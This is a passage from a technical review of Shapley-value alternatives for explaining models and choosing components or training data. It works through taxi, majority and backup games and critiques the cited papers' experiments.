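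All 12 models are small tree ensembles, and the only measure of success is the inclusion AUC, which is higher when a ranking reaches high worths quickly. An analyst who wants to divide a bill or find out what happens when a component fails learns little from it. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that they have also developed non-linear scores that optimise the inclusion AUC directly, and these might be a better starting point for someone who cares only about this measure.

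Giving up linearity also makes the computation slower. For tree models, fast algorithms compute the linear scores exactly, but the non-linear ones need a separate optimisation for each prediction. On the six datasets with more than 30 inputs, Li and colleagues had to estimate them from a sample of 1,000 coalitions per input, or at least 30,000 evaluations per prediction.

The scores still describe an additive approximation for every value of p. In the majority game, all these rules estimate 1/4 for one voter, 3/4 for two and 5/4 for all three. By these estimates, the second and third voters each add 1/2, but the second actually adds 1 and the third adds nothing.

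## Dividing joint effects unequally, or not at all

Riders 2 and 3 save 12 together, and the Shapley value splits this saving equally between them. Someone might prefer to give more of it to rider 3, who has the higher solo fare, or to rider 2, who has less money. An analyst can do so by dividing the joint-effect terms unequally.

### Fixed shares

Suppose the analyst decides in advance what share of each group's joint effect goes to each member. No share is negative, and the shares within a group add up to 1. The scores are then

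score(i) = Σ over all groups T that contain i of share(i, T) × w(T)

The divisions of a game that arise in this way form its Harsanyi set. Equal shares give the Shapley value. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) recommend this family for explaining machine-learning models. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to prediction intervals to work out which inputs make a prediction uncertain.

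The rule stays linear because the shares don't depend on the game. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) proves that it also satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom, so symmetry is the only one of Shapley's four axioms it may violate.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe the Weber set, in which the analyst instead chooses a probability for each order of arrival and gives each player their average marginal contribution under those probabilities. If rider 1 always boards first and rider 3 last, the three riders pay 6, 6 and 30. If the order is always reversed, rider 3 pays the whole 42. Each player's share of a group's term is the probability that they arrive last in that group, so the Weber set is part of the Harsanyi set.

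Weighting the orders unequally is useful when the analyst knows what causes what. In the earlier model f = x1 + x3, where x2 always equals x3, x2 and x3 scored 1/4 each. If x2 causes x3, the analyst can allow only orders in which x2 comes before x3. x2 then scores 1/2 and x3 scores 0. Il Idrissi and colleagues credit this use of causal knowledge to Frye and others (2020). If the analyst is wrong and x3 causes x2, these two scores will be the wrong way round.

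The Harsanyi set contains some odd divisions that no mixture of orders can produce. In the majority game, the analyst could give voter 1 the whole triple term of −2 and nothing from the pairs. Voter 1 then scores −2, even though adding voter 1 never lowers a coalition's value. Under any mixture of orders, a voter's score lies between 0 and 1, because a voter's marginal contribution is always 0 or 1.

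If no joint effect is negative, the Harsanyi set is the same as the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its own worth. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) relies on this theorem, which Vasil'ev proved in 1981. In the all-or-nothing game, for example, both sets contain every division of the 1 that gives no player a negative amount. The theorem doesn't cover the majority game, whose core is empty.

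### What no division can repair

An analyst needs a reason to choose one of the many available divisions. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the usual axioms reveal little about models and that only efficiency matters, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. But efficiency alone isn't enough to choose a division, since a rule that gives the entire prediction to the first input in the spreadsheet is also efficient. Their argument that the worth function matters more than the division is more convincing.

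They illustrate it with the model f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where the inputs are standard normal and correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the prediction at the point (1, 0) is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. If an absent input is drawn from its distribution given the other input's value, x1 alone adds 1.5, x2 alone subtracts 0.5, and their joint effect is −0.5. The Shapley values are 1.25 for x1 and −0.75 for x2.

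That is a strange score for x2, which is exactly average and contributes nothing to the formula at this point. Dividing the joint effect differently doesn't help, because x2 still scores −0.5 even if all of it goes to x1. Il Idrissi and colleagues get scores of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 with another worth function, which replaces the conditional averages with a different kind of projection. These scores add up to the prediction itself, not to its difference from the average.

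### Shares in proportion to what players produce alone

The shares can also depend on the game, and the rule is then usually no longer linear. Proportional division, the rule that charged each rider 70% of their solo fare, is the simplest example:

score(i) = v(N) × v({i}) / Σ v({j}) over all players j

*Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) derives this formula from axioms. The proof first determines the scores for totals that are whole-number multiples of the sum of the solo worths. It then extends them to fractional multiples, and finally to all totals by continuity.

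Proportional division ignores every coalition between the single players and the full group. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2018), in *The proportional Shapley value and applications*, study a rule that takes them into account. It divides each joint-effect term in proportion to the solo worths of the group's members:

score(i) = Σ over all groups T that contain i of w(T) × v({i}) / Σ v({j}) over the members j of T

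Rider 1's solo fare is 6. The pair with rider 2 saves 6, of which rider 1 gets a third, and the pair with rider 3 saves another 6, of which rider 1 gets an eighth. Rider 1 also bears a tenth of the triple's correction of 6, and so pays 6 − 2 − 0.75 + 0.6 = 3.85.

| Rule | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Rider 3 | Riders 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 5 | 35 | 7 |
| Proportional division | 4.2 | 8.4 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
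| Proportional Shapley value | 3.85 | 6.53 | 31.62 | 10.38 |

Under proportional division, riders 1 and 2 pay 12.6 between them, although a cab for just the two of them would cost 12. They would save money by leaving rider 3 behind. The proportional Shapley value avoids this because it uses the fare for that pair.

It also treats any two riders evenly, in that each saves the other the same percentage of the other's solo fare. Rider 1 pays 3.85 if rider 2 comes along and 5.25 if rider 2 stays at home, a saving of 1.40. Rider 2 saves 2.80 when rider 1 comes along. Each saving is 23% of that rider's own solo fare. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the two savings are equal in money, at 1 each. Either kind of balance, together with efficiency, determines the corresponding rule if it holds for every pair of players in the game and in all its smaller versions.

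The proportional Shapley value is linear only among games whose solo worths are in the same proportions, because it then divides joint effects the same way in each game. It also violates Young's monotonicity condition, though less severely in this example than proportional division does. If rider 3's solo fare rises from 42 to 100, rider 1's share rises from 3.85 to 3.97, whereas under proportional division it rises from 4.2 to 5.1.

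Il Idrissi and colleagues use a proportional rule, called proportional marginal effects, to detect an input that the model ignores. The model is f = x1 + x2, and the ignored input, x3, has a correlation of ρ with x1. The worth of a set of inputs is the share of the variance in predictions that the set explains. The Shapley value gives x3 a score of ρ²/4, which is 0.16 for ρ = 0.8, while x1 gets 0.34 and x2 gets 0.50. The proportional rule gives 0.50 each to x1 and x2, and 0 to x3.

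This method measures what is lost when inputs are removed. Removing x3 loses nothing as long as x1 is there. Removing x1 loses 0.18, and removing both loses 0.50, which leaves a joint loss of 0.32 to divide. The method divides it in proportion to the individual losses, 0.18 and 0, so all of it goes to x1. If the proportional Shapley value starts instead from what the inputs explain alone, x3 scores about 0.20, even more than its ordinary Shapley value. Proportional shares therefore show that x3 is redundant only when they are combined with removal.

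### Solo worths near zero or with different signs

Cab fares are all positive, but model inputs can push a prediction up or down. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, show what this does to proportional division:

| Input 1 alone | Input 2 alone | Both | Proportional scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | −2 and 3 |
| 10 | −9 | 15 | 150 and −135 | 17 and −2 |

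In the first row, the solo effects add up to −1 but the total is 1. Dividing by the negative sum flips the signs, so the input that lowers the prediction gets the positive score. In the second row, the solo effects nearly cancel, so the formula divides by their sum of 1, which inflates the scores to 150 and −135. With two players, the proportional Shapley value gives the same results as proportional division.

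Sign conflicts can occur even when both solo effects are positive. In the office-occupancy record, the light level alone raised the expected probability by 0.16 and the hour alone by 0.01, but together they lowered it by 0.23. Proportional division assigns −0.22 to the light level and −0.01 to the hour.

Hiraki and colleagues correct the order of the scores by switching to a second proportional formula whenever the total and the sum of the solo effects have different signs. In the first row of the table, the scores become −1/3 and 4/3. In the second row, the signs agree, so the scores remain 150 and −135.

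If all solo worths are zero, as in the majority game, there are no proportions to use. The analyst can instead divide the joint effects in proportion to the final scores, which must then match the scores that the division produces. Scores of 1/3 for each voter meet this condition, but so do 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the analyst would need another reason to prefer the symmetric answer.

### First and last contributions

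Hiraki and colleagues favour a rule that corrects the total by equal rather than proportional amounts. For each player, it needs only what they add to the empty coalition and what they add when they join last.

1. Give each player the average of these two contributions.
2. Compare the sum of the averages with the total to be divided.
3. Spread the difference equally over the players for whom at least one of the two contributions is not zero. Everyone else scores 0.

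In the taxi game, the riders add 6, 12 and 42 to the fare when they come first and 0, 0 and 30 when they come last. The averages are 3, 6 and 36. Their sum exceeds the fare by 3, so each rider's share falls by 1. The riders pay 2, 5 and 35, the same as under the Shapley value.

The rule, also called ESENSC, requires at most 2n + 2 worths. That is 34 for 16 inputs, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values, and 1,026 for 512 inputs.

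For four or more players, Hiraki and colleagues prove that it is the only rule with these five properties, as long as at least one player has a non-zero first or last contribution:

- Efficiency and the null-player axiom hold.
- In a game with no joint effects beyond pairs, each pair's effect is split equally.
- If replacing one player with another changes every coalition's worth by the same amount in two games, the gap between their scores is the same in both games. This applies only if both players have a non-zero first or last contribution in each game, and if the set of such players is the same in both.
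- The scores depend on the worths of at most 2n + 2 coalitions.

The Shapley value satisfies all of these except the limit on coalitions. A rule with the first four properties must already use the empty coalition, the full coalition, each single player and each coalition that lacks one player, 2n + 2 coalitions in all, and the limit rules out any others. The limit is a computing budget, as Hiraki and colleagues present it, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer these scores to Shapley values when an analyst can compute both.

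The rule equals the Shapley value when no joint effect involves more than two players. When joint effects involve three or more, the two values can differ even in sign. In one of Hiraki and colleagues' examples, the rule gives −0.05 to a player who never lowers the worth of any coalition, while that player's Shapley value is 0.075.

ESENSC handles backup systems particularly poorly. In the majority game, nobody adds anything when they come first or last, so the rule gives no answer. If a fourth player who always contributes 1 joins the game, the full group produces 2. The Shapley value then gives 1/3 to each of the three voters and 1 to the fourth player. ESENSC gives the fourth player 2 and the voters nothing, although the voters together account for half the output. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give false zeros and can underrepresent interactions in coalitions of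 intermediate size.

### Closeness to SHAP as a test

Their experiments measure how close the scores come to exact SHAP in both size and ranking. They used 1,000 records from each dataset, a fifth of them for testing.

| | California house prices | HELOC credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 8 real ones, plus random noise | 6 to 16 of 22 real ones |
| Models | Neural network, XGBoost | The same two, and a random forest |
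| ESENSC | Consistently close to SHAP | Close to SHAP, with a rank correlation near 1 |
| Proportional rules | Large, unstable deviations | Unstable, worst without the repair for reversed order |

ESENSC was usually closer to exact SHAP than the common approximations. Kernel SHAP was far off on the neural network for house prices. Permutation SHAP used about ten times as many model evaluations as ESENSC. One of the two TreeSHAP settings fills in absent inputs differently from the exact SHAP calculation used in the comparison, so part of its distance from the exact values comes from that difference rather than from estimation error.

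The house-price experiments used up to 512 inputs, but exact SHAP was feasible only up to 16, so the results for larger models concern only speed. All inputs beyond the first eight were noise. Real inputs with overlapping information would be a harder test.

Closeness to SHAP is the right measure for someone who wants SHAP values but lacks the computing power to calculate them. It can't show that a rule is better than SHAP, because any improvement would count as an error. Since ESENSC and SHAP agree exactly when there are no joint effects beyond pairs, close agreement may mean only that these models have few joint effects among three or more inputs. In that case ESENSC has the same shortcomings as an additive summary, but takes less computation. The proportional rules' distance from SHAP likewise doesn't prove them wrong, but a score of 150 for an input that adds 10 alone is a problem whatever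 score SHAP gives it.

### Passing effects down a hierarchy

All these rules assume that any set of players can form a coalition. In a company, though, people may work only in certain teams, and teams in certain departments. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, replace the full list of coalitions with a directed graph. The players are the starting points, called roots. Arrows lead from the players to the groups they form, and from those groups to larger ones, but never in a cycle.

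Each node's joint effect is its worth minus the joint effects of all the nodes below it. The method divides this effect among the players according to the number of paths that lead from each of them to the node:

score(r) = Σ over all nodes y of w(y) × (paths from r to y) / (paths from all players to y)

In the ordinary graph of all coalitions, every member of a group has the same number of paths to it, so the rule gives the Shapley value. The rule stays linear because the shares depend only on the graph. A weighted version lets the analyst give some arrows or players more influence. The worths can also be vectors instead of single numbers, which helps with models that represent words or images this way.

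One example has three people, a, b and c, who each produce 1 alone. Persons a and b form a team that produces 2, so the team has no joint effect. The team and c together produce 7, so their joint effect is 7 − 2 − 1 = 4. Each person has one path to the full group and gets a third of the 4, for a score of 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. An earlier rule, which averages over the routes from the bottom of the graph to the top, gives 5/3 each to a and b and 11/3 to c.

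Forré and Jansma argue that a team with no joint effect shouldn't change anyone's score, and they make this an axiom. An analyst can therefore delete the team's node from the graph without changing the scores, provided that new arrows preserve the number of paths that ran through it. The axiom determines the formula when combined with linearity and a rule that, in graphs without intermediate levels, each arrow into a node carries an equal share.

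That holds in the example but not in general. Suppose a also forms a team with c that produces 2, and both teams lead to the full group. Person a now has two paths to the full group, while b and c have one each. The joint effect of 4 is split 2, 1 and 1, and the scores become 3, 2 and 2, even though neither team produces more than its members do separately. Whoever draws the organisation chart can therefore influence the scores. The unequal split may be reasonable if a holds the two teams together, but the worths alone don't justify it.

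The scores can also add up to more than a group can produce when its possible arrangements exclude each other. In another example, two people produce 2 and 1 alone, and together they solve two puzzles, producing 4 or 5 depending on who takes which puzzle. Their scores are 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to 6 because the formula counts the joint effects of both arrangements, although only one can happen.

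For a system with a known hierarchy, the main gain is that the analyst needs worths only for groups that exist. For three people in one chain of teams, the analyst needs five worths, one per node, rather than one for each of the seven coalitions. When the graph is a full binary tree, as some sentence parse trees are, the amount of calculation grows only linearly with the number of players.

### Scoring inseparable players as one group

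Another option is not to divide joint effects at all. Sivill and Flach sort the inputs into groups that don't interact with each other and give each group a single score, equal to the group's worth on its own. In their model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), x1 scores 1 and the group {x2, x3} scores 2. If each group counts as one player, these scores are the Shapley values, because the game between the groups is additive.

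Their method, Shapley Sets, finds the groups without testing every pair. It takes one input A and compares it with all the remaining inputs B at once. They interact if

| v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) | > ε

for a small threshold ε. If they do, the algorithm splits B in half and tests each half, continuing until it has found the individual inputs that interact with A. It adds these to A's group and checks whether the larger group interacts with anything else. The number of steps grows roughly as n log n.

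The approach also handles duplicate inputs. In the model where x2 always equals x3, the two form one group if absent inputs follow the data. That group scores 1/2, as x1 does, and leaving out x2 would not change either score.

In the taxi game, every rider interacts with the others, so all three end up in one group with a score of 42. This is correct but doesn't help split the fare. The majority game reveals a flaw in the search. When the algorithm compares voter 1 with voters 2 and 3 together, it gets 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and so treats voter 1 as not interacting with them. It then puts voters 2 and 3 in a group that scores 1, and voter 1 gets 0. Starting with voter 2 would exclude voter 2 instead. With a real model, the algorithm tests randomly chosen data points, some of which may reveal the interaction, but it can still miss interactions whose effects cancel.

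Sivill and Flach first tested Shapley Sets on three artificial functions with seven inputs. It had no error on any of them, while the Shapley values had average errors of 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54. But they defined the correct score for each input as the worth of its whole group. For f = 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), both inputs should then score 2, so their Shapley values of 1 count as errors. The test therefore shows that Shapley Sets found the right groups, but it doesn't show that group scores are better.

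A test with correlated inputs is more informative. Sivill and Flach trained a boosted-tree model on data from a known linear formula, then trained it again after adding a copy of one input. The numbers are average errors against the formula's coefficients times the input values:

| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Sets | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Shapley value, absent inputs follow the data | 0.073 | 0.150 |
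| Shapley value, absent inputs drawn independently | 0.082 | 0.110 |

The methods have similar errors without the copy. Adding it roughly doubles the error of the Shapley value when absent inputs follow the data, but barely changes the error of Shapley Sets.

On three real or benchmark datasets, they removed the highest-scoring input or group and measured how far the prediction still was from the baseline. Lower is better:

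| Dataset | Shapley Sets, independent | Shapley Sets, following the data | Kernel SHAP | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Diabetes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Correlation | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

Sivill and Flach report that Shapley Sets did best on every dataset, but their figure of 0.010 for TreeSHAP on the diabetes data contradicts this. That figure may be a misprint, since its standard deviation is 0.082. The comparison also favours groups, because removing several inputs usually changes a prediction more than removing one. They recognise this and add a second measure, the gap between the sum of the scores and the prediction. Shapley Sets had the smallest gap on two datasets, but on the diabetes data Kernel SHAP's gap was 0.004, against 0.017 for the better version of Shapley Sets.

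Sivill and Flach attribute the unstable diabetes results largely to the threshold ε. When the values filled in for absent inputs follow the data distribution, even weak correlations can look like interactions, and small changes in ε can merge or separate groups. The model f = x1·x2·x3 has a different problem, because all its inputs form one group at any sensible threshold. They suggest searching for factors that multiply as well as terms that add, which could separate the three inputs.

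## Choosing components or data from the scores

Engineers use scores like these to decide which broken part to repair first, and machine-learning teams use them to decide which training data to keep or buy. Both usually sort by score and take from the top until the budget runs out. This works in an additive game, but it can fail in a system with a single backup.

### Two backups and a third component

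Components A and B are redundant, so either one produces 10 and both together still produce 10. Component C always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, because A and B split the 10 equally. An engineer who can use only two components and chooses the two with the highest scores gets 10 from A and B, when A and C would produce 14.

Dropping the linearity axiom doesn't help. The Banzhaf value, the least core, and Li and colleagues' p-norm method for every p above 1 all give the same scores of 5, 5 and 4.

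No rule that gives A and B the same score can reliably find a best order, which is either A, C, B or B, C, A. For sorting to guarantee one of these orders, C would need a score between those of A and B. But A and B are interchangeable, so every symmetric rule gives them the same score, and C must come first, come last or tie with both. If all three tie, breaking the tie at random gives a best order only one time in three.

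| Order | One component | Two components | Three components | Sum (inclusion AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 10 | 14 | 14 | 38 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 14 | 34 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 14 | 14 | 32 |

A symmetric rule can still be right for one particular budget. If each component's score is what the full system would lose without it, A and B score 0 and C scores 4. The top two are C and one of the backups, A or B, which is the best pair. But if the budget allows only one component, the highest score belongs to C, which produces 4, while A or B alone would produce 10.

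A pair term solves the problem. At order 2, the formula

v = 10·mA + 10·mB + 4·mC − 10·mA·mB

is exact for every coalition, and the −10 cancels the second backup. The scores have to come from an efficient rule, though, because those of the Shapley interaction index would value A and B together at 0.

### Deciding what to repair

Reliability engineers already rank components by Shapley value. *Importance measures for degrading components based on cooperative game theory* uses it to measure how much each degrading component contributes to a system's loss of reliability. Such a ranking explains the loss, but it can be a poor guide to which components to repair. Suppose two independent backups have each gone from a reliability of 1 to 0.5. The system's reliability has fallen from 1 to 0.75, and the Shapley value attributes half of that loss, 0.125, to each backup. Repairing either one recovers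 the full 0.25, so repairing the other as well adds nothing.

Winnewisser, Beer, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2025), in a conference paper that Svitek and colleagues cite, propose choosing the repairs with an approximate formula. Their example is a city's street network with many broken components and a limited repair budget. Nobody can simulate every subset of a large network, so they approximate its functionality with a linear or quadratic expression and apply known optimisation algorithms to that. In outline, an engineer would:

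1. Simulate the network for a sample of sets of working components.
2. Fit the coefficients of the expression to the results, for example by least squares.
3. Find the affordable set of repairs with the highest predicted functionality.

In the linear case, the coefficients are a generalisation of the Shapley value. A quadratic expression can also take into account which components still work. Let ci and cij be the fitted coefficients, and let ri be 1 if the engineer repairs the broken component i and 0 otherwise. The predicted gain is

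gain = Σ bi·ri + Σ cij·ri·rj, with bi = ci + Σ cij over all working components j

where the sums in the gain run over the broken components and over pairs of them. Suppose A still works while B and C are broken. Then B has a coefficient of 10 − 10 = 0 and C has one of 4, so C is the right repair. Sorting by Shapley value would put B first and gain nothing.

The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The abstract of the 2025 paper mentions no trial on a real network, and Svitek and colleagues report no measured test of their version either. An optimiser also tends to pick sets that the formula overrates, and the order-2 formulas overrated sets of three players in the four-player all-or-nothing game. The engineer should therefore simulate the few most promising sets before spending any money.

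### The difficulty of the quadratic search

If the expression is linear and all repairs cost the same, the engineer can sort the coefficients. If the costs differ, the choice becomes a knapsack problem, which standard methods handle well when the costs are moderate whole numbers.

Pair terms make the search much harder. Suppose each component adds 1, but some pairs clash and each clashing pair subtracts 2. If a set contains a clash, dropping one of the two components loses 1 and regains at least 2. The best set is therefore the largest one without clashes. If we draw the components as a network with links between those that clash, this is the largest set of components with no links between them. A fast method for maximising any quadratic expression would thus find the largest such set in any network. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists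 doubt that one exists. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, since there are about 75 billion ways to choose ten repairs from 60.

Fast algorithms find the best set exactly if no pair term is negative and there is no budget limit. When components back each other up, an engineer can pick the component with the largest gain, recalculate the gains and repeat. This greedy method chooses A, then C, then B in the example above. It reaches at least 63% of the best possible gain for a given number of components if an extra component never lowers the worth and never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one.

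Street networks can break the first of these conditions. In a textbook example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers each need 65 minutes to cross a town. After the town opens a shortcut that takes almost no time to drive, they all use it, and each trip takes 80 minutes. If such a road were damaged, repairing it would make traffic worse, so even a city with unlimited money shouldn't necessarily repair everything.

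### Keeping or buying training data

Training data can be redundant in the same way. Wang and colleagues imagine three clients who pool their data to train a model, and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In one scenario, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the first two sources, and client 3 has data from the third.

| Clients included | Accuracy, first scenario | Accuracy, second scenario |
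|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client scores 1/3 in both scenarios. A buyer who sees only the scores can't tell that clients 1 and 3 are a better choice than clients 1 and 2 in the second scenario.

Wang and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. For any two different training sets, neither empty nor complete, no rule that uses only the Shapley scores to decide which one gives the better model does better in the worst case than flipping a coin. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues sets the same limit.

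The proof uses games in which every player scores 0. Adding a large enough multiple of a suitable game of this kind to the original game reverses the comparison without changing the scores. Similar constructions give the same result for the Banzhaf value and for leave-one-out scores, which measure the drop in value when one example is removed from the full training set.

This is again a worst case over all worth functions. Real accuracies lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the worths can vary, so some scores do settle the question. If one client scores 1 and the rest score 0, that client must raise the accuracy from 0 to 1 in every coalition it joins.

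Wang and colleagues also describe two situations in which selecting by Shapley value is optimal. In the first, the data consists of clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the worth, whatever else is in the training set. If there are k clean examples, they have the top k scores and form the best set of size k. This guarantee covers only size k, so selecting half as many examples by score may still produce near-duplicates.

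The second situation covers every size. It requires the worth to be a non-decreasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one for each example:

v(S) = f(w0 + Σ wi over the members of S)

The best set of size k then consists of the k examples with the largest weights, and ranking the examples by Shapley value gives the same order. This class is slightly wider than the T-additive games because f can have flat stretches, so it includes the majority game, where f jumps from 0 to 1 at two voters, and the taxi game, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. It doesn't include the backup example, where B alone is worth more than C alone, but A and C together are worth more than A and B together. B would need a larger weight than C to satisfy the first comparison and a smaller one to satisfy the second.

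Wang and colleagues give kernel classifiers as an example of a learning method that fits the condition. In these classifiers, each training example casts a weighted vote on how to label a test case, and the worth is 1 if the votes for the correct label win and 0 otherwise. But this argument covers only one test case at a time. Accuracy on a whole test set averages many such functions, each with its own weights, and the average may not belong to the class. Suppose either A or B is enough to get ten test cases right, and another four need C. Each case satisfies the condition by itself, but counting the correct answers over all 14 gives the backup example again.

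In their main experiments, they trained logistic regression classifiers and estimated the scores from 40,000 training subsets. They compared the highest-scoring examples with 50,000 random selections of each size. On clean data, selection by score ranged from only slightly better to worse than the average random selection, and it was much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, selection by score came close to the best random selection or beat it. They measured accuracy on the same validation data that defined the worths, so results on new data could be less favourable.

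They also tried to predict when the scores will work. For each dataset, they made 200 versions with up to half of the labels flipped. For each version, they fitted a function of the form above to the subsets they had already measured, so the check needed no further training runs. Selection tended to be better when the misfit was smaller. When the misfit was large, the results varied too much to predict. They are less sure that the misfit can be compared between different kinds of data.

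A second theorem bounds the misfit in terms of how strongly the accuracies of similar training sets correlate. This bound is too weak to be of much use. Even for an additive game, where the misfit is 0, the bound is more than half the variance of the worths.

### Searching for a ranking directly

In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) look for scores that rank the inputs to a decision tree well, instead of sorting by Shapley value. They judge a ranking by two metrics. The insertion metric is the inclusion AUC divided by the number of inputs. The deletion metric is the same calculation with inputs added from the bottom of the ranking, and should be low.

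TreeGrad-Ranker doesn't optimise either metric itself. It uses a related goal, which is to find a set S that maximises

½ × [ v(S) − v(all players outside S) ]

Searching all sets is too slow, so the method gives each input i a probability zi of being present, independently of the others. The expected worth then changes smoothly with these probabilities. Its slope with respect to zi, called the gradient, is the expected marginal contribution of input i. The algorithm works as follows:

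1. Start with all probabilities at 1/2.
2. For each input, calculate the expected marginal contribution with the current probabilities z and again with 1 − z, and average the two.
3. Raise or lower each probability in proportion to this average, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat, and use the mean of the averages from all steps as the input's score.

With a single step, this gives the Banzhaf value. Later steps give more weight to coalitions close to the set the search is moving towards, and to their complements. For a tree with L leaves, calculating one gradient takes time proportional to L. The scores satisfy equal treatment and monotonicity, and an input that always adds the same amount scores that amount. The scores do not satisfy linearity or efficiency.

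Because of equal treatment, the method can't solve the backup example, and it returns 5, 5 and 4 like the others. Its goal also ranks the pairs wrongly, valuing A and B at (10 − 4)/2 = 3 but A and C at only (14 − 10)/2 = 2. This happens because subtracting the worth of the complement cancels pair effects. In any game without joint effects of three or more players, every step gives exactly the Shapley values. Any advantage over the Shapley value on real trees must therefore come from joint effects of three or more inputs.

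Even then, the search can make the ranking worse. Suppose three inputs add 12 only when all three are present, and a fourth always adds 5. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 5, so the fourth input ranks first. After 100 steps at the step size used in the experiments, TreeGrad-Ranker gives the other three inputs 5.97 each and ranks the fourth last. The insertion metric falls from 8 to 7.25 and the deletion metric rises from 7.25 to 8, so both get worse.

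Li, Yu and Low tested the method on nine datasets, with 200 predictions from each tree. They compared it with the Banzhaf value, nine Beta Shapley values and a greedy search. For some competitors, they used whichever Beta Shapley value scored best on the metric for each prediction, which made those competitors harder to beat.

The paper on TreeGrad-Ranker presents its results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Its discussion of the results describes the method as significantly better on insertion and "competitive" on deletion, but its abstract claims significantly better results on both. A version using the more advanced ADAM optimiser had almost converged after ten steps.

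Averaging the gradients at a few fixed probabilities gives the exact Shapley values, much as in Quadrature-TreeSHAP. An older algorithm, Linear TreeShap, had a numerical error up to 10^15 times larger. Rounding errors could change how a deep tree's inputs rank by Shapley value, so it is worth checking which algorithm the software uses.

### Matching the output to the task

The backup example has a different answer for each of four common tasks:

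| Task | Output needed | Answer for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Share out a result that all three have produced | A division | 5, 5 and 4 |
| Add components one at a time until the money runs out | A ranking | A, C, B |
| Spend a fixed budget on two components | A chosen set | A and C |
| Find out what happens when components fail | A prediction for every coalition | 10·mA + 10·mB + 4·mC − 10·mA·mB |

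The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide the total here, and the equal scores for A and B are fair. But the scores should not also be used to decide which of the two to buy.

A ranking is useful when nobody knows in advance how many items will be chosen. If the number is known, it is better to search for the best set of that size, because there may be no ranking that gives the best set at every size. Suppose a generalist produces 10 alone and two specialists produce 3 each alone. The two specialists produce 15 together, and the generalist produces 13 with either of them. The best single choice is the generalist, but the best pair is the two specialists, so no ranking is right for both sizes.

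A prediction formula takes the most work but is the most versatile. If it is accurate, an analyst can use it to search for a set or a ranking and can apply any division rule to the predicted worths. The analyst can't work back from these results to the formula, since the scores 5, 5 and 4 also fit three components that don't interact.

A data buyer may need more than one of these outputs. If the sellers are A, B and C and the buyer wants two datasets, the right choice is A and C. Paying all three sellers their Shapley values would give 5 to B, whose data adds nothing once the buyer has A's. Without B, the game is additive and the shares are 10 for A and 4 for C, but A might have to accept less because the buyer could buy from B instead.
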